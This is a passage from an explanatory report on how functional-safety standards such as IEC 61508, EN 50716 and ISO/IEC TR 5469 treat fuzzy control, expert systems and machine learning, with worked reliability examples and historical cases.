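None of these failures injured anyone. In 1986 a race condition in the conventional software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, contributed to fatal overdoses. No accident blamed on a fuzzy controller or an expert system is as well known. The lack of a well-known accident has several possible explanations, and it is much weaker evidence than a systematic search of accident records would provide.

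The best-documented explanation for expert systems is that companies kept them away from dangerous work. In *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Uhrig (1989) wrote that most expert systems in operation, particularly in the United States, worked outside the control room or served people other than reactor operators. They planned refuelling, advised welders and scheduled maintenance. One system for a test reactor could list the refuelling moves in under 30 seconds, a job that had taken days or weeks. All of Uhrig's American examples were limited to giving advice, and only those that presented emergency procedures dealt with safety-related systems.

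Bernard, who led much of MIT's work on reactor control, came to a similar view with a colleague, Washio. In *The Utilization of Expert Systems within the Nuclear Industry* (1989), they considered expert systems usable for interactive diagnosis and for managerial tasks such as checking compliance with regulations. Nine years later the IAEA still advised against letting expert systems control equipment directly in safety-related situations, noting that the commercial tools of the time could not guarantee a response within a fixed time.

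Companies in other industries were cautious too. In Britain, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that working expert systems were relatively simple in form and scope. A survey of British organisations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that they were used very little, and often in routine roles.

Accidents would also be rare if few systems were in use. Uhrig cites a count of 287 expert systems for the electric power industry, of which 8.7%, or about 25, were for control. Even if all 25 had run continuously for five years without an accident, their combined operating time would have been only 1.1 million hours, short of the 3 million needed for SIL 1. Fuzzy control of reactors was rarer still. Ruan described fuzzy technology in nuclear engineering as being in its infancy in 1997, and BR1's controller had only temporary permission to run.

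Good design is a more plausible explanation for the record of the fuzzy controllers that drove trains and ran kilns, since their roles were not low-risk. Automatic train control could stop a Sendai train whatever the fuzzy controller did, and kiln operators usually had time to take over. Remote Agent gives some direct support for this explanation, because its fault occurred in service and the people in charge could switch the program off before it did any damage.

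Some accidents may also have involved fuzzy control or expert systems without anyone recording it. An investigator might write "controller fault" without mentioning that the controller was fuzzy, especially if the manufacturer avoided the word, as Honda did with its "grade logic". If an operator followed bad advice from an expert system because of automation bias, the report might blame the operator. The same could happen with learned models unless investigators record which model and version was running and what advice or commands it gave.

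## What the standards say about artificial intelligence

IEC 61508, the general safety standard, first appeared in 1998, 18 years after fuzzy controllers for cement kilns went on sale. It dealt with artificial intelligence in one row of a table and a short description. Engineers still disagree about what that row covers.

### One row in table A.2

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. Its table A.2 grades techniques for designing a program's overall structure, with a separate grade for each safety integrity level. A late draft, IEC (1997), includes these rows:

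| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A fault-correcting program repairs an error while it is running and carries on. Dynamic reconfiguration moves the software's work to whatever hardware still functions after a failure.

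Part 7 describes the AI technique in clause C.3.12, which became C.3.9 in the 2010 edition. The 2000 text, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, is surprisingly favourable. It says AI would support fault correction, fault forecasting, maintenance and supervision "in a very efficient way", because the rules might come directly from the specification and engineers could check them against it. This describes an expert system, and one of the clause's two references is a 1989 textbook on expert systems. That reasoning does not apply to a neural network, which has no such rules to check.

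A note below the description refers to the negative entry in table A.2 and to a warning that a safety system should normally discard faulty data rather than correct them, because the system can correct only a fixed share of errors.

Suppose a train's speed sensor reads zero while the train is moving. A simple program discards the reading and applies the brakes. A fault-correcting program might estimate from earlier readings that the train is travelling at 55 km/h, and let it continue. If the train is really travelling at 70 km/h and the limit is 60, the wrong estimate hides the fact that it is speeding, and the train continues when the simple program would have braked.

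### Fault correction or all AI?

On a narrow reading, the row covers only this kind of repair. *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards for AI in the workplace, describes the entry as concerning AI functions for error correction. The rest of the table supports this reading, since its first six entries all concern detecting faults or coping with them. Dynamic reconfiguration, which also lets a system rearrange itself after a fault, has the same grades.

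The Austrian signalling system ELEKTRA also supports the narrow reading. Its rule-based checker is a safety bag, a technique the table recommends from SIL 2 upwards. If the AI row covered every use of AI, the table would both recommend and advise against ELEKTRA's checker.

People nevertheless often read the row as a recommendation against AI in general at SIL 2 and above. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) takes this view, as does *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. Lundteigen goes further and reads the current edition as ruling AI out.

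*Foreseeing the Impact* objects that any use of AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and compare with its specification. These are fair objections to a neural network, but they do not depend on the AI row. If the IEC deleted that row, a network would still have trouble meeting the rest of the standard. For example, the 1997 draft also highly recommends static analysis and coding standards from SIL 2 upwards. Engineers can apply both to the program that runs a network, but neither has an obvious counterpart for the weights.

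A rule-based checker could meet much more of it. The narrow reading fits the text better. The choice between the readings matters most for rule-based systems, because a general ban would exclude them even when engineers can specify and check every rule.

### What "not recommended" requires

Under the 1997 draft, a developer may use a technique marked "not recommended" but should explain the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The same applies to a developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique.

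A company that wants AI fault correction in a SIL 2 system would therefore have to explain why discarding bad readings is not good enough and give evidence that the corrections are safe. At SIL 1 it would not need this justification, but the rest of the standard would still apply.

In practice, this may differ little from a ban. If the assessor refuses to agree, a company that has already paid for the development has to start again, so a cautious manager will choose a technique that needs no special argument.

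### Process plants and the fuzzy control standard

According to *Foreseeing the Impact*, standards derived from IEC 61508, including those for machinery and the process industries, are as strict about AI as the original. The process-industry standard is IEC 61511. American companies had used their own standard, ISA 84, since 1996, and replaced it with a slightly modified IEC 61511 in 2004.

IEC 61511 limits AI partly through the programming languages it covers. It applies to programs that plant engineers write in restricted languages, such as diagrams that connect ready-made blocks. Anyone who writes safety software in a general-purpose language has to follow part 3 of IEC 61508 instead. Developing a neural network or a new inference engine would normally require a general-purpose language, so table A.2 of that part would apply.

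Meanwhile, another IEC committee treated fuzzy control as ordinary engineering. IEC 61131-7, published in 2000, is part of a series on programmable controllers, the industrial computers that run most factories. It defines a common language for describing a fuzzy controller's inputs, classes, rules and methods of calculation, so that engineers can move the controller between different manufacturers' equipment.

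The methods of calculation need to be explicit because the same rules can give different commands. In the first kiln example, two rules called for a 5% fuel cut, one with strength 0.25 and the other with 0.6. That example counted both rules, and the result was a cut of 5.5%. IEC 61131-7 also allows a designer to keep only the stronger of two rules that lead to the same command:

(0.25 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10) ÷ (0.25 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 7 ÷ 1.25 = 5.6

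The difference is small, but an engineer who moved the controller to new equipment without recording this choice would change its behaviour even if the rules stayed the same.

IEC 61131-7 gives engineers a common language for describing a fuzzy controller precisely enough to review and test. Following the standard does not make the controller safe, because engineers can still write wrong rules in that language. The standard does not conflict with IEC 61508, since most fuzzy controllers belonged to the normal control system and other equipment performed the safety functions.

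### The railway standards

EN 50128, the European standard for railway control and protection software, adopted the general standard's entry on AI fault correction. In EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, the entry is titled "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and is no longer limited to correcting faults.

EN 50716 makes no recommendation for or against AI in software with only basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1. The broader title caused a new misunderstanding about whether the row also applied to programmers' tools. For instance, a company might want a language model to draft test cases for a signalling program without putting any AI into the signalling system itself.

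A draft amendment of April 2026, published in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would add guidance on artificial intelligence but no new requirements. Its table would apply to functions that run in the finished system, but not directly to support tools or the production of source code.

Tools would still have to meet the existing rules, which classify them by the harm an error could do. The lowest class, T1, covers tools such as text editors, whose output does not become part of the program. T2 tools help with testing, so a fault in one may leave a mistake undiscovered. T3 tools produce output that can end up in the running program. Under the amendment, AI tools could belong to any class.

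The draft also covers tools that change over time. If a supplier keeps updating a cloud-based model, the railway company may be unable to reproduce a result it used a year earlier. The company should therefore record the versions of the model and data, and may need to keep local copies.

For machine learning in the running system, the draft lists four problems that it does not expect existing techniques, or those under development, to solve with confidence:

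- The training data may leave out situations that occur in practice.
- Engineers cannot tell how much of the trained software their tests have covered.
- The model may have learned a different function from the one they intended.
- Small deliberate changes to the input may mislead it, and it may rely on patterns that are not causes.

The code that trains the model and the code that runs it are easier to handle, because programmers write both in the conventional way. Under the draft, that code should meet the SIL of the function. The draft does not specify how engineers should show that the trained model also meets the SIL.

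CENELEC, the European committee responsible, asked for comments by 26 June 2026, and iTeh lists April 2027 as the publication date.

### Sorting AI by its role and by how well engineers understand it

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, was the first broad guide to AI and functional safety from the international standards bodies. It is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

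TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: carrying out a safety function, controlling equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and helping engineers develop a safety function. It divides these uses into more specific usage levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make automatic decisions | ELEKTRA's checker |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make automatic decisions | A program that warns staff about a deteriorating sensor |
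| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that writes code for an automatic shutdown |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automatic decisions | A tool that writes code for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the protection has to act |
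| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A program on an isolated computer that sorts maintenance records |

The second part of the classification sorts the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods. Class III covers AI for which no known methods are sufficient.

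If separate equipment shuts off the fuel when the kiln gets too hot, the fuzzy kiln controller with nine situations is outside the safety function. It belongs at level C because bad rules would make the shut-off act more often. People wrote the controller's rules and chose its numbers, and TR 5469 treats parameters that engineers set by hand as class I, so existing standards can cover the controller.

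If a neural network did the same job, the usage level would stay the same but the class might change. TR 5469 states that a deep learning model is likely to fall into class II or III. At level C, a class II network must meet an additional set of requirements, and a class III network has no known route to approval.

TR 5469 allows engineers to treat a learned model as class I if they can analyse and verify it after training. For a kiln network with two inputs, they could calculate and check a table of its commands, as designers did for some fuzzy controllers, and install the table in place of the network. They could not do this for a network that receives camera images of the flame.

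The scheme also allows learning during operation only at level D. NASA's F-15 networks would not qualify, because they could affect the aircraft's safety. The restriction also conflicts with Winther and Fredriksen's argument that an AI behind an independent safety function can keep learning. Such an AI is level C, because it can still bring the plant to its limits more often. TR 5469's stricter rule is justified, because an estimate of how often the protection will have to act becomes unreliable if the controller keeps changing.

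The scheme is least helpful for class II, which involves most of the difficult decisions. It calls for "an appropriate set of requirements" at each level, but engineers have to work out most of them for themselves, which can be hard. One of its examples, "Detect all pedestrians on the road", leaves unclear whether a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian. Some standards for industrial sensors avoid this problem by defining detection through measurements, for example by requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can test that requirement with any sensor technology, but it does not guarantee that every person will produce enough pixels.

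### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 does not describe feedback control, which fuzzy controllers and NASA's networks perform. The text he quotes divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model for tasks such as making a prediction. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, so engineers can check it with existing methods.

In adaptive flight control, the controller itself would correspond to the algorithm. It contains the neural network and commands the control surfaces, and a wrong command can cause an accident. Ladkin concludes that neither existing standards nor TR 5469 adequately covers the safety of adaptive controllers.

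The published TR 5469 partly avoids this criticism because its wording differs from the passage Ladkin quotes. It separates a model from its parameters and recognises that the parameters often hold the knowledge that matters for safety. In a neural controller the parameters are the weights, so the published text correctly places the difficulty there.

The objection about feedback remains. TR 5469 acknowledges in a note that its main diagram leaves out feedback loops in systems that change the real-world situation. These loops matter because a controller's mistakes affect the conditions it must handle next. Suppose a network was trained on records in which a kiln was never more than 20 degrees from its target. If the kiln is now 5 degrees too hot and the network cuts the fuel by slightly too little each time, the error might grow by 10% with each correction. After 15 corrections, the error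 would be 5 × 1.1¹⁵, or about 21 degrees, which is outside the range of the training data. By contrast, a mistake by a program that sorts photographs does not usually make the next photograph harder to recognise.

A test on stored examples can therefore underestimate the danger of a controller.

Ladkin also warns that the report's informal status may not matter outside the standards committees, because courts use such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

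### The rules in late 2026

The IEC is preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 that uses the classes from TR 5469. The first vote on the draft of part 3 ran from February to May 2025. According to the IEC (2026), the final votes on parts 1, 3 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

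BSI, the British standards body, published the draft scope of part 1 for comment. The draft covers class I software directly, and class II software only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although the hardware that runs such software can still have a SIL.

This would be better for fuzzy controllers and expert systems than a general ban. If engineers can specify and review the rules by existing methods, the draft would treat the software like any other. But the old table row may remain. TR 5469 describes it as under review, and the IEC does not mention it in its list of the main changes to part 3.

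TS 22440 is to have several parts. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a proposal for the guidance part, describes a joint group of specialists in AI and in functional safety. The proposal's scope includes the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, with more detail on machine learning. The comment period for a third part, with worked examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The examples could be especially useful to developers of class II systems, who have few approved designs to copy.

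Aviation has taken a similar approach. The aircraft software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace their code to written requirements, and nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement in the same way. *Foreseeing the Impact* describes the standard as banning AI at high integrity levels, which is misleading because the obstacle is the tracing requirement.

The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write a separate machine-learning process, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The group decided to begin with models that finish learning before they enter service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency made the same choice in its 2024 guidance, which covers AI that assists people or works with them. These models do not change in service, so the authority can approve the version that will fly.

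Nuclear regulators have so far relied more on general principles. *Foreseeing the Impact* lists IEC 60880, the standard for the most safety-critical nuclear software, among those that exclude AI at high integrity levels. In September 2024 the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators advise developers to consider how much the AI can do without a person and how serious a failure would be. They also emphasise established safety engineering, which is compatible with using a learned controller behind separate protection, as in the 2026 test on Purdue University's reactor.

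### Caution and its price

The argument for caution about AI starts with how reliable safety functions must be. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, compares SIL 4 with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. It says that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track.

Accuracy and SIL measure different things, so comparing them also requires knowing how often a train meets a dangerous obstacle. If that happens once in 1,000 hours and the detector misses 1 obstacle in 100, the detector fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, which is at the least strict end of the SIL 1 range. To reach the least strict end of SIL 4, it could miss only 1 obstacle in 100,000.

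There is also little agreement on what would count as good evidence. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, notes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that no generally agreed norms exist for good safety practice with AI. It recommends precaution when the consequences can be severe and the uncertainty is high. But British regulators can accept an argument from first principles when no suitable standard exists, so the lack of a standard need not end a project.

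The car industry has had fewer restrictions. *Foreseeing the Impact* points out that the automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, did not mention AI and so did not advise against it. ISO published a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

By then, driving software had been involved in fatal accidents. Ladkin describes one in Arizona in March 2018, when an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking system that Volvo had built into the car. The accident shows the danger of removing a separate protection system before the learned system has proved reliable, although one accident cannot show that a stricter standard would have saved her.

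The opposing criticism is that the rules kept out useful techniques. Entzinger and Ruan blamed safety regulations for making an adaptive fuzzy controller almost impossible to use on a real reactor. The Analog Devices post suggested that the benefits of AI might become so great that the guidance would have to change, and cited the favourable description in part 7 as a reason for some hope.

The evidence for this charge is limited. IEC 61508 did not prevent the early successes, since Sendai's trains and the first ELEKTRA systems were in service before it existed. Nor did it stop companies from using fuzzy control in normal control systems. The fuzzy controller at the BR1 reactor was dropped, but the reactor had little need for it. A list of abandoned projects would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish their reasons for not starting a project.

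The charge is more convincing for rule-based safety software. An engineer who proposed a checker like ELEKTRA's today might have to persuade an assessor that "artificial intelligence" in table A.2 does not cover every program with an inference engine, and that work would not make the checker safer.

Refusing to approve a learned model can also lead to deaths if the existing safeguard is poor. Suppose train drivers fail to notice 1 obstacle in 10, and a camera system misses 1 in 20. If their mistakes were independent, the two together would miss 1 in 200. The camera system would be far too unreliable for SIL 4, but the railway would be safer with it, as long as false alarms did not cause too many sudden stops and drivers did not become less attentive.

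Level C in TR 5469 includes AI that clearly reduces risk but whose failure would not make the remaining risk unacceptable. The railway could therefore install the camera system as an extra precaution, while still assuming in its safety case that drivers miss 1 obstacle in 10. The railway would gain the benefit without having to prove a level of reliability that nobody can yet demonstrate. But it could not use the camera system to justify removing the driver or raising the speed limit.
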